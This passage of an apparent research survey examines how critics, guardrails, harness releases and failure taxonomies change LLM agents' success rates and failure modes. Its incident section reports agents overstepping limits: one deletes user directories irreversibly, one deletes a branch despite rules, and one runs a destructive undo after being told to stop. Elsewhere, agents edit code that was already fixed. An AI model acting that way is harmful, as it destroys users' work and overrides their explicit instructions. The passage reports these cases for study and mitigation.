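A critic with a high AUROC ranks runs well but may still trigger corrections at the wrong times. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B alone got 58 right. With the critic, 78 of the runs received at least three corrections. At most 42 of those runs were on questions the agent had got wrong alone, so at least 36 were on questions it had got right.

These runs had 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, so the score fell from 58 to 54. The recovery rate was 17% and the disruption rate 19%, which puts the threshold at 53%, above the agent's failure rate of 42%. Two runs of the unchanged agent would also differ on some questions, so the critic didn't necessarily cause all 18 changes. This variation can't explain the much larger fall for MiniMax-M2.1, because its three runs without the critic scored between 61% and 69%.

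The recovery and disruption rates for MiniMax-M2.1 are less reliable than its success rates. Vasudev and colleagues count 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions across HotPotQA and GAIA, or about one disruption per recovery, but elsewhere they give a ratio of 7.3 disruptions per recovery.

Letting the critic choose when to intervene helped little compared with intervening equally often at random steps. Qwen-3-8B scored 49.0% on HotPotQA with random timing and 51% with the critic's timing at the standard setting. Across all the settings tested, scores with the critic's timing ranged from 43% to 54%, depending on how sure the critic had to be before the harness intervened. A larger, 14-billion-parameter critic didn't predict failure any better than the small one, probably because both learned from the same limited data.

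Vasudev and colleagues also estimated what a perfect critic could achieve by counting only the corrections to runs that would otherwise have failed. By this estimate, success on HotPotQA would rise by 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. A perfect critic would not disrupt runs that were going to succeed, but the agent would still have to make good use of the corrections it received.

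The standard warning said only that the action might lead to failure and asked the agent to reconsider. When the agent's own model instead wrote a warning based on the task and the run so far, Qwen-3-8B's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without a critic. MiniMax-M2.1's score fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Corrections that identify a specific mistake can do much better. Naik and colleagues tested guardrails that explained what was wrong with individual tool calls, and these rescued far more runs than they spoiled. By the formula above, such guardrails help any agent that fails more than about 2% of its tasks, and the agent in this test failed 26%. The losses on HotPotQA are therefore evidence against vague warnings from an overactive critic rather than against correction in general.

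A correction can come too soon even when the error is real. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs of agents operating desktop programs and websites. The agents resolved 725 of these errors without help, often within a few steps. The desktop agents resolved 55% of their errors and the web agent 33%. Duan and colleagues recommend saving corrections for errors that the agent is unlikely to resolve alone, and they trained a model to predict which errors those are. They tested the model's predictions but not whether acting on them led to more completed tasks. Their data also can't show how often a correction would have spoiled a recovery already under way.

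### What a failed call leaves in the context

A correction or a rejected tool call, such as one that a safety verifier blocks, can have a lasting effect because its text stays in the agent's context. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with Qwen3-8B on household tasks from ALFWorld. They paused runs partway through, changed only the recorded history, and let the agent continue from the same point in the task with the same number of actions left.

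In some continuations they added one to three failed actions with their error messages. In others they added neutral text of the same length, or deleted failed actions from the history. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when they made these edits a quarter of the way through a run.

| Turns added or deleted | Failed actions added | Neutral text added | Failed actions deleted |
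|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | +20.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | not reported |

Adding failed actions reduced success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than adding neutral text. The results were similar when the additions came halfway through a run, and three repeats of the experiment with additions a quarter of the way through gave nearly the same figures. With three added turns, however, most of the loss came from the extra length alone.

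The gain of 20 points from deleting two failures is harder to interpret. It applies only to runs that already contained two failures, so it can't be compared directly with the gain from deleting one. Deletion also shortens the context, and Wang and colleagues did not control for that.

The causal effect of past errors is much smaller than a simple comparison of runs would suggest. In ordinary runs, the agent succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions, and 6.7% of the time when failed actions made up at least two-fifths of it. Much of that gap probably arises because harder tasks produce more errors and are less likely to end in success. Wang and colleagues found similar gaps for larger models and other kinds of task, but those comparisons can't separate the effect of errors from task difficulty.

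The experiment suggests that when a developer adds a critic or a guardrail, each rejection does a little harm, even if the rejected action changed nothing. A useful explanation can outweigh that harm. The errors added in the experiment were artificial, so the agent could learn less from them than from an error message about its own mistake. A harness that undoes an action could also delete it from the context, although the agent might then try it again.

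### Asking a model to fix working code

A false alarm amounts to asking a model to repair something that isn't broken. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) tested this in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, using C++ programs people had submitted to programming contests. They gave each program to a model, said it might or might not contain bugs, and asked for a fix if one was needed. They then gave the model its own revised program and repeated the request for up to 100 turns. The model never saw earlier versions, test results or a description of what the program was meant to do.

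The table shows how often a single turn broke a correct program and how often it repaired an incorrect one. The damage rates come from runs that started with a correct program, and the repair rates from runs that started with an incorrect one. The last column applies the threshold formula to these rates.

| Model and type of edit | Damage rate | Repair rate | Share of programs that must be wrong for a turn to help |
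|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one fix at a time | 29.3% | 2.3% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 16.5% | 10.1% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one fix at a time | 42.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whole file | 9.9% | 1.9% | 84% |

In these runs, the models always chose the most likely next token. When they chose tokens with some randomness instead, rewriting the whole file broke a correct program in only about 1.5% of turns, but it repaired an incorrect one in less than 0.5%.

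In some runs, the model reversed its own edits. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, changed a length calculation from *l* − *k* + 1 to *l* − *k*, then changed it back in the next turn, each time explaining why the existing version was wrong. Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a signal inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that tracked whether the model considered a program buggy. Turning this signal down stopped the edits, so every correct program was preserved but no incorrect program was repaired.

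These two models are weak by current standards, and they often couldn't tell whether a program was correct because they didn't know its purpose. But stronger agents with much more information still make unnecessary edits. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) gave agents 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified for bugs that had already been fixed in the code. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, changed the code anyway in 35–65% of cases. The study counted any code change as an error, so these figures don't show how often the agents broke something.

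When the agent was told to reproduce the bug first, and to leave the code alone if the bug was gone, it correctly left more of the already fixed programs alone. The share rose from 65.0% to 80.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5% to 88.5% with GPT-5.4 mini. But when the earlier fix was incomplete, the agent also wrongly left the code alone more often. That rate rose from 70.7% to 81.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 77.3% to 93.6% with GPT-5.4 mini.

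Agents seem to over-edit less when there is a real bug to fix. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 7,660 successful runs and found that about 11% of the code in an average agent's patch was unneeded. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of 18 models left less unneeded code than human developers.

### How test results change the outcome

A model can use test results to decide when to stop revising. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) started with one correct and one incorrect version of each of 27 short Python functions. Qwen2.5-14B revised each version five times, starting from the same code each time, and the experiment varied what information the model received about the tests. Each figure in the table is out of 135 attempts.

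| Information given to the model | Correct programs broken | Incorrect programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Current test results with details | 4 | 120 |
| No test results | 10 | 126 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 17 | 119 |
| Failure report from an older version | 34 | not tested |

Current test results didn't increase the number of repairs, but the model broke the fewest correct programs when it had them and the most when it had an outdated failure report. The difference between these two conditions was statistically significant, while the difference between 4 and 10 could easily be chance.

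A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, broke 12 correct programs when given the outdated report, 5 when given current results and none when given no results. In all 5 failures with current results, the model replied that the work was done but included no code. The harness counted these replies as broken programs, although it could have kept the existing version.

The agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested also made fewer unnecessary edits when the project included a passing test for the bug. With the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the fixed code alone in 72.7% of cases, up from 65.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 70.0%, up from 60.5%. The test helped only partly, perhaps because the agent still decided whether to run it and accept its result.

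A harness can make that decision itself. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) asked seven models for a repair only when a program failed its tests. Allowing up to four repairs raised every model's score, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on one set of short programming problems and by 16.0 to 30.0 on another. This method can't break a program that passes, so its disruption rate and threshold are both zero by design. But Arimbur used the benchmark's tests both to guide the repairs and to grade the results. Ordinary projects often have incomplete tests, so a program can pass them and still be wrong.

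Protecting good code can also block useful changes. Gao and colleagues built a guard that ran extra tests on each proposed change and kept the last version that had passed. With Qwen2.5-7B, the number of correct programs that were broken fell from 13 to 0 out of 135, but the number of incorrect programs repaired also fell, from 100 to 93. All 13 broken programs came from three functions, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

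### Choosing among finished runs

The guard chooses among versions within a single run. A developer can instead run the agent twice on the same task without intervening, then choose between the finished results. This avoids disrupting the agent during a run, but the selector can still choose the wrong one.

Suppose exactly one of the two runs succeeds on a share *u* of tasks, and the selector picks the successful one with probability *a*. A single run succeeds on half of those tasks on average, so selection changes the success rate by

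*u*(*a* − ½).

A selector that guesses gains nothing, and a perfect one gains *u*/2. Vasudev and colleagues compared perfect selection with perfectly targeted correction on HotPotQA.

| Agent | One run alone | Correcting only runs that would fail | Perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

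Both methods assume perfect knowledge of which runs fail. In this comparison, a second attempt without a critic rescued more tasks than a correction did, so some of the recoveries credited to correction may come from trying again. A separate analysis in the same paper found smaller gains from perfect selection, 5.3 points for Qwen-3-8B and 5.6 for GLM-4.7. By those figures, selection has little or no advantage over correction for these two models.

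Real selectors are far from perfect. When Vasudev and colleagues used their critic to choose between finished runs, it picked the successful one for 7 of 11 questions with GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 with Qwen-3-8B. The overall success rate rose by 1.5 points with GLM-4.7 and fell by 2.6 points with Qwen-3-8B, as the formula predicts. They recommend choosing among finished runs when disruptions outnumber recoveries, but this depends on a better selector than the one they had. With so few questions, their results can't show whether the critic is better than guessing.

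Where reliable tests exist, they can be used to choose among attempts. Arimbur compared one attempt followed by up to four repairs with five independent attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed its tests. Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8% with repairs and 79.9% with independent attempts. Repairs did better for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%), and the methods tied for Qwen3 32B. Repairs used fewer tokens for all four models, and less than half as many for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The independent attempts also used more randomness, so the feedback used in repairs may not explain the whole difference.

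Running a task twice also requires a way to discard one of the results. A developer can test two patches on separate copies of a project, but an agent that sends emails or changes a customer's order may have no copy to work on. The only options may then be to correct the agent during the run or to check each action before the agent takes it.

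## What observation of deployed and evolving agents shows

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of an agent and tested it on benchmark tasks. Real agents go through months of releases, and their users bring long sessions, unusual settings and files they can't risk losing. Watching these agents can reveal failures that no benchmark task would trigger, and harms that build up over many small changes. But observation doesn't provide a comparison in which only the fix differs. A release usually bundles several changes, and the model, users and tasks may all change in the same month.

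### Thirty-five releases with the same model

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, removed part of this problem by keeping the model fixed. They tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding harness from Alibaba. They ran the model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server so nobody could update it during the study. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, with ten minutes per attempt, for 3,500 runs in total.

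The success rate averaged 30.5%, with no significant trend over the releases (Spearman correlation 0.208, *p* = 0.231). Token use, however, rose 71%, from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. Later releases started with a prompt about 8% longer and called the model 18% more often per task. Each extra call uses many tokens because the harness resends the whole conversation every time.

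Random variation could still hide a slight improvement in later releases, since two identical runs disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, or about six in 50. With that much disagreement, a release's score would vary with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points even if nothing changed, and 35 repeats of one release would typically produce scores spanning about 10 points. The actual scores ranged from 23% to 39%, so some releases probably did differ. Changes between consecutive releases are harder to judge, because the largest gain Ben Sghaier and colleagues report was 7 points, and chance alone would produce one or two changes of that size over 34 steps. Their claim that the agreement between runs rules out chance as the cause of the fluctuations therefore seems too strong.

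The study didn't count failure modes, but its figures show that the mix of failures changed. Depending on the release, the agent produced a patch for between 52% and 94% of tasks and solved between 23% and 39%. The release with the fewest patches therefore had wrong ones on at most 29% of tasks, and the release with the most had wrong ones on at least 55%. Between these two releases, missing patches fell from 48% to 6% of tasks, while wrong patches rose by at least 26 percentage points. Exposure would produce this pattern, although the releases differed in many other ways.

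Releases with a larger share of bug fixes than the previous release tended to use more tokens, but their success did not change significantly. The correlation was 0.339 (*p* = 0.050), but it is one of 66 that the study tested, and about three would reach that level by chance. Comparing the steps with the best and worst changes in token use showed a clearer difference (*p* = 0.008 after correction for multiple tests). The same releases contained other changes, so neither result shows that the fixes caused the extra token use.

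Some changes reduced the agent's token use and others increased it. One release repaired the feature that compresses long conversations, which had been letting the context grow without limit. Tokens per task fell from 231,000 to 170,000, and success stayed about the same. Another release rewrote the search tools and changed how their output reaches the model. Success stayed at 26%, but tokens rose by 52% and tool calls rose from 7.3 to 10.6 per task. The project's automated tests passed both times because they check whether the software works, not how much work the agent does. The sizes of these two effects are uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Elsewhere it gives the 52% increase as 139%, and it names a release that used 217,000 tokens as the one that used the fewest.

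### An automated editor in the developer's place

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, had a language model maintain an agent's harness. This was a benchmark experiment, but it imitates what developers do between releases. The editing model read the agent's trajectories, looked for recurring failures and revised the harness, and then the agent tried the tasks again. The first harness had only a bash tool. The experiment allowed five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and used three models, each as both agent and editor.

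The edits were sensible. The editor added instructions to produce the required files early, copy fragile data before changing it, and recheck the requirements before finishing. When instructions stopped helping, it added code, such as a counter that warns the agent when it is running out of turns and a check that prevents it from finishing while a required file is missing.

The table shows average success across the three models. The last column shows the results when the agent gets five separate attempts with the original harness, which takes the same number of runs.

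| | Original harness | Edited harness | Best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test results available | 68.2% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Test results available | 67.6% | 69.7% | 82.0% |
| Tasks the editor never saw | 63.2% | 63.2% | not applicable |

A task counts as solved in the 82.0% figure if any of its five attempts passed its tests. Without test results, the edits lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. On the 34 unseen tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points. Each model made 68 attempts at these tasks, so the gain and the loss each amount to about one attempt.

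Some hard tasks stayed unsolved throughout. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning those tasks require and to constraints that no harness can change. When they edited the harness separately for each task, most of the edits stored a solution to that task instead of a general strategy. For the CompCert task, for instance, the editor wrote down which version of a required program to install and told the agent to allow more time for the build. Such a note can help with the next attempt at the same task but not with other tasks. This is one reason rules for accepting an edit should require testing it on tasks that the editor hasn't seen.

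Wang and colleagues add that the growing prompt can cancel some of the gains, but they didn't test this by removing text. They also didn't count failures by kind, so the way the agent fails may have changed even though the average stayed flat.

Editing for a single task worked much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. An agent scores higher by finishing levels in fewer moves. Letting the agent write its own notes, tools and instructions as it played raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. But scores fell on 4 of the 25 games with the first model and 6 with the second. The largest drop, from 100 to 74.3, was in a game the agent still finished but in more moves.

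### Causes of failure in 21 combinations

If changing the harness completely reshuffled an agent's failures, the same model should fail for quite different reasons in different harnesses. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models in three harnesses on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. For each of 1,184 failed runs, the researchers labelled the cause of the decisive error, the one that determined the outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people read each trajectory and settled its final label.

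Errors in handling information, which the paper calls epistemic errors, caused 57.9% of the failures. The agent could have avoided these mistakes with information it had or could easily check, but it ignored, forgot or misread that information. In one run, the system reported that the program sudo was not installed, and the agent concluded that it lacked permission to do the task. Missing knowledge or skill caused another 32.8% of the failures, and obstacles in the environment caused nearly all the rest.

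| Failures caused by errors in handling information | MiniSWE | OpenHands | Terminus2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 51% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 57% | 80% |
| Devstral 2 | 59% | 52% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58% | 64% | 64% |
| Kimi K2 | 62% | 51% | 59% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 60% | 44% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 62% | 58% |

These errors were the largest category in all 21 combinations, which suggests that changing the harness does not redistribute every kind of error. The controlled comparisons of whole harnesses did find different failure profiles, but those profiles mostly described how runs ended, such as by timeout or by stopping early. A harness can affect how a run ends without changing the underlying cause of the failure.

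Claude Sonnet 4 varied the most. Combining the shares with its success rates gives roughly 33 failures of this kind and 25 others in OpenHands, compared with 43 and 11 in Terminus2. Most combinations have between 50 and 70 failures, so differences of up to about 18 percentage points could easily be chance. Claude's difference of 23 points is larger, but it is the largest of 21 comparisons, so it could be chance too.

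The method could also have missed some shifts. Zhao and colleagues left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, and 1,197 of the 5,040 planned runs never produced a complete trajectory. A harness that turned wrong solutions into timeouts might therefore have looked much the same as before. The main category also covers five kinds of error, and the paper gives figures for each kind only for all combinations together.

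The timing data suggest one reason why a fix might expose another failure. The median decisive error came at step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. A developer who fixes the visible error may be treating a consequence of an earlier mistake, and the run may then fail in some other way.

### Developers' own accounts

Developers know what they changed and when, and some have published accounts of what went wrong. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces many complaints to three changes, all meant to save time or reduce text.

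On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program look frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, but it misjudged how much the worse results would matter. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

The second change, on March 26, deleted old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour, so that they would resume faster and use fewer resources. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. The agent kept working but lost the record of why it had chosen its earlier actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also kept the system from reusing stored input, which probably increased total resource use and, Anthropic believes, made users reach their usage limits sooner.

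On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. After complaints, engineers removed prompt lines to measure the effect of each and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it. The account doesn't give the number of tasks or reruns behind the 3%, so the drop is hard to compare with ordinary variation.

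Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. The changes reached different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague, general decline. At first, neither staff use nor the usual tests reproduced the problems.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, describes a similar accident with one of OpenAI's Codex models. Cursor's prompt told the model not to waste tokens, and the agent sometimes abandoned ambitious tasks as not worth the tokens. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* warns that shortening a tool's output can raise the total cost if the agent then needs more calls to get the missing information.

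OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's report, says that no single large problem explained them, but that some features had side effects. One such feature is compaction, which summarises a conversation when the context window is nearly full so that the session can continue from the summary. Tests showed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose.

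Another side effect came from constrained sampling, a form of the constrained decoding that Arbuzov and colleagues cite as a fix for format errors. In Codex, an implementation bug led the model into unfamiliar token sequences, and some answers switched language mid-sentence. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so a benchmark with a few hundred runs could easily have missed it.

The team also found changes that did no visible harm. An improvement to the file-editing tool cut token use by about 10% with equal performance on several tests. Two months of prompt changes caused no regression that the tests could detect. These results are useful because harmless fixes rarely appear in such accounts, which companies usually publish after complaints.

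### Incidents reported by users

Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 incidents from public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In three of them, a control failed even though the user had understood it correctly. One Gemini CLI user wrote rules against dangerous commands, and the program listed 14 of the rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch of the project twice. A Codex user set a filter to hide certain system variables from the agent, but another feature restored them from a saved copy. The filter worked when that feature was switched off, so the conflict between the two caused the failure. In the third case, a schedule limited to 17 runs started 116, according to the user's logs.

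In three other incidents, controls blocked actions the user had authorised. Users of the Codex desktop app had given it full access and told it never to ask for approval. A hidden policy still rejected deletions they had explicitly requested, and they could not approve the deletions because the app never asked.

Some agents responded to an obstacle by doing something worse. When Claude Code couldn't move some folders because the destination wasn't empty, it permanently deleted the originals, and the user lost five project directories that had no backup. The user's account is the only source for this case. The deletion resembles the harder methods that blocked agents turned to in experiments, but the obstacle here was an ordinary file error, not a mitigation. A Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" during unwanted edits. The agent stopped editing, then undid its changes with a command that can destroy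 unsaved work, without first checking for any.

One incident shows more directly how a harness instruction can cause a failure. A mode in Claude Code included an instruction to prefer shell commands for reading and writing files. The user had safety rules that loaded only when the agent opened a file with its dedicated reading tool, so the agent worked without them. One of its shell commands corrupted a file, and the damage spread to the backups before the user noticed.

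None of this shows how often such failures happen. Yan searched 1,161 reports, judged 106 that looked informative, and kept only those in which a control or an expected limit appeared to have failed. Calculating a rate would require the number of sessions that used the same controls without trouble, which nobody knows. The reports are also skewed toward failures, because users may complain in detail when a rule causes a deletion but usually have nothing to report when it prevents one.

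## Labelling failures so that the whole distribution can be counted

User reports can't show how often an agent fails, but a developer who keeps the trajectories can count failures before and after a fix. Counting them requires a list of failure modes, a definition of each, and a rule for which errors in a run to record. A poor rule can create a false error shift or hide a real one.

### One run counted four ways

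Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in how a program handles dates. It opens the right file and submits the same malformed edit twice. Its third edit is valid but doesn't fix the bug. The agent then runs one test unrelated to dates, sees it pass and reports that the bug is fixed.

The developer then installs a better editing tool. In the next run the first edit goes through, and everything else happens as before. The table shows the counts before and after the change under four rules.

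| What the developer records | Malformed edit | Wrong solution | Inadequate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Decisive error | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Each failure mode once | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Every occurrence | 2 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

If the developer records only the first error, the new tool seems to have produced a wrong solution. But the agent had reached that stage and written the same wrong solution before the tool was added, so the tool neither caused nor exposed the failure. If the developer records only the decisive error, the tool seems to have done nothing. The other two rules show that malformed edits disappeared and the other errors stayed. Counting each mode once per run is usually more stable than counting every occurrence, since an agent stuck in a loop can repeat one error dozens of times.

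Fan and colleagues labelled each failed run with the earliest stage that went wrong, and Zhao and colleagues labelled each one with the decisive error. With one label per failed run, the categories add up to the total number of failures, and a transition table needs only one outcome per task. But most of the errors go unrecorded. In the TRAIL dataset, which Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) used in *EDGE*, annotators marked 841 errors in 148 trajectories, so one label per trajectory would leave out 82% of the errors.

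A developer can keep both kinds of information by recording every failure mode that occurs in a run, the step where each one first appears, and which error was decisive. Those labels are enough to compute the first three counts in the table.

### MAST and its annotator

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a widely used list of failure modes that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere published in 2025. Its 14 modes fall into three groups: failures of specification and system design, such as repeating finished steps; failures of coordination between agents, such as ignoring a teammate's input; and failures of verification and termination, such as stopping too early. According to Sebin and colleagues, the taxonomy is based on more than 1,600 trajectories from seven agent frameworks.

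A language model does the labelling. It reads a trajectory along with definitions and examples of the modes, then decides for each mode whether it is present, so one run can carry several labels. The annotator's agreement with human experts was 0.77 on a measure called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Suppose both find a given failure mode in 30% of trajectories. They would agree by chance on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%, so a kappa of 0.77 means they actually agree on about 90%. If one annotator never found the mode, the two would still agree 70% of the time, but kappa would be zero.

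The 0.77 figure applies to one model and one procedure, and other models may do much worse. Hou and colleagues gave several models the definitions of 13 MAST modes and asked them to reproduce the dataset's labels for 393 conversations between agents. When GPT-5 marked a mode as present, the dataset's label matched only 27.6% of the time, averaged across the modes. Marking modes at random would do about as well, because 30.5% of the possible labels are positive. The dataset's labels may contain mistakes too, but a developer who changes the model or the prompt should measure agreement again.

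MAST's developers also used it to guide repairs. Sebin and colleagues, who include some of those developers, report that manual fixes such as better prompts improved performance by at most about 15.6%, while changes to a system's structure improved it by up to 53%. The structural changes included adding an agent that keeps reminding the others what has happened, and controlling more strictly when a run ends. The two figures come from separate experiments, so they aren't directly comparable. They also measure overall performance, not individual failure modes.

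Labels should cover successful runs as well as failed ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that investigate problems and reported incorrect verification in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. If a developer labels only failed runs, a fix that makes some of them succeed will also remove their remaining errors from the count, even though the agent still makes those errors.

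### Failures that fit nowhere

No list of failure modes suits every agent. MAST has no mode for a malformed edit or a timeout, so the developer of a coding agent would have to add them. MAST also assumes that the agents share a goal. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller, and each had private documents and tools. They read the trajectories, described what went wrong, and merged the descriptions until the categories settled at 20 failure modes. In one of these, an agent writes in its final report that a document was "not provided" when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it.

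A list of failure modes written before a fix can easily miss a failure that the fix induces. Without an "other" category, the labeller has to leave that failure out or force it into the nearest mode. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of agents whose search for consensus anchored them on a midpoint. No MAST mode fitted well, so the paper chose mode 2.4 as the closest and described that mode as agents reaching different interpretations of the same target. But in the version of MAST that Hou and colleagues used, mode 2.4 means withholding information. Anyone adding up the labels could count this case as withheld information, a different problem that needs a different fix.

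After a fix, the developer should read the runs in the "other" category and look for a new pattern. If there is one, it needs its own definition, and the labeller has to relabel the old trajectories as well as the new ones. Otherwise the new mode's count before the fix will be zero only because nobody looked for it.

### A full count after collaboration training

In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) count failures across all 14 modes. They trained three small models to work in teams. In the training task, each agent sees part of a table of ratings, and the team must find the option with the highest total. An agent earns a reward for sharing a rating that makes the correct option look more likely to its teammates, for asking for a useful missing rating, and for using what it has learned.

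This mitigation changes the model instead of the harness, but the count works the same way. GPT-5 mini used MAST's original prompt to label conversations from three tasks that were not part of the training. The table shows the percentage of conversations with each failure, pooled across the models and tasks. Each group row counts a conversation once if it has any failure in that group.

| Failure | Before training | After training | Change |
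|---|---|---|---|
| **Specification and system design** | 88.2 | 88.3 | +0.1 |
| Disobeyed the task | 5.6 | 6.1 | +0.5 |
| Disobeyed its role | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Repeated steps | 85.1 | 85.6 | +0.5 |
| Lost conversation history | 9.5 | 9.8 | +0.3 |
| Unaware of when to stop | 18.5 | 22.4 | +3.9 |
| **Coordination between agents** | 67.8 | 62.0 | −5.8 |
| Reset the conversation | 0.0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
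| Went ahead without clarification | 36.4 | 32.0 | −4.4 |
| Drifted from the task | 7.9 | 8.5 | +0.6 |
| Withheld information | 18.5 | 18.7 | +0.2 |
| Ignored other agents' input | 26.3 | 22.8 | −3.5 |
| Acted against its own reasoning | 42.5 | 38.8 | −3.7 |
| **Verification and termination** | 58.8 | 53.5 | −5.3 |
| Stopped too early | 6.8 | 8.8 | +2.0 |
| No or incomplete verification | 51.3 | 45.9 | −5.4 |
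| Incorrect verification | 20.1 | 20.8 | +0.7 |

Two groups improved and the third barely changed, but nine of the 14 failure modes became more common. Four modes fell by a combined 17.0 labels per 100 conversations, while the nine that rose added 8.8, offsetting about half of the improvement. The average conversation had 3.29 failure modes before training and 3.20 after.

Much of this doesn't show up in the group totals. About 85% of conversations had repeated steps both before and after training, so most already counted towards the specification and system design total, and a further failure of that kind in the same conversation couldn't change it. When the individual modes are added up, labels in this group rose from 118.7 to 123.9 per 100 conversations. In the verification and termination group, more conversations stopped too early even though the group's total fell.

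Most of the rises are under one percentage point and could easily be chance. The two largest both concern stopping, and a significance test is needed to tell whether they exceed ordinary variation. Pooling the models may also hide a larger shift in one of them.

The larger of the two, in agents unaware of when to stop, might not be harmful. In two of the three tasks, every agent has to speak in each of five rounds, even if the team has already agreed. After training, Qwen3-8B shared its private facts in its first message more often. On one of these tasks, the rate rose from 61.1% to 69.0%. If this helped teams agree sooner, they would have had more rounds left in which to repeat themselves. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but someone could by reading the newly labelled conversations.

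The unit a label counts also matters. On one task, Qwen3-8B's teams disclosed 74.3% of their private facts after training, up from 68.5%, yet the pooled rate of withheld information stayed almost the same. The disclosure rate counts facts, while the withholding rate counts conversations. A team that used to hide two facts and now hides one discloses more, but a judge may still mark its conversation for withholding.

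### Repairing one error and checking the others

Counts before and after a fix show which failures changed, but not whether one error led to another. Hou and colleagues' method, EDGE, tests this by repairing a single error inside a recorded run. It works in five steps:

1. Find pairs of errors, A and B, in which A tends to come first and B is more common in runs that contain A.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the passage where A first appears, following a template for that kind of error. The template for a formatting error, for example, forbids adding new facts.
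3. Continue the run from the rewritten passage, keeping every tool result as it was in the original.
4. Have one judge compare the old and new passages and decide whether A is gone. Only successful repairs count.
5. Have another judge compare the rest of the two runs and label what happened to B: disappeared, delayed, weakened, unchanged, earlier, strengthened, emerged or not observable.

On TRAIL, repairing the earlier error made the later one disappear in 57.5% of trials. Hou and colleagues kept a pair of errors if repairing the earlier one lowered the frequency of the later one by more than 15 percentage points, and 12 of the 13 candidate pairs met this threshold. For instance, correcting formatting errors reduced later failures in handling context.

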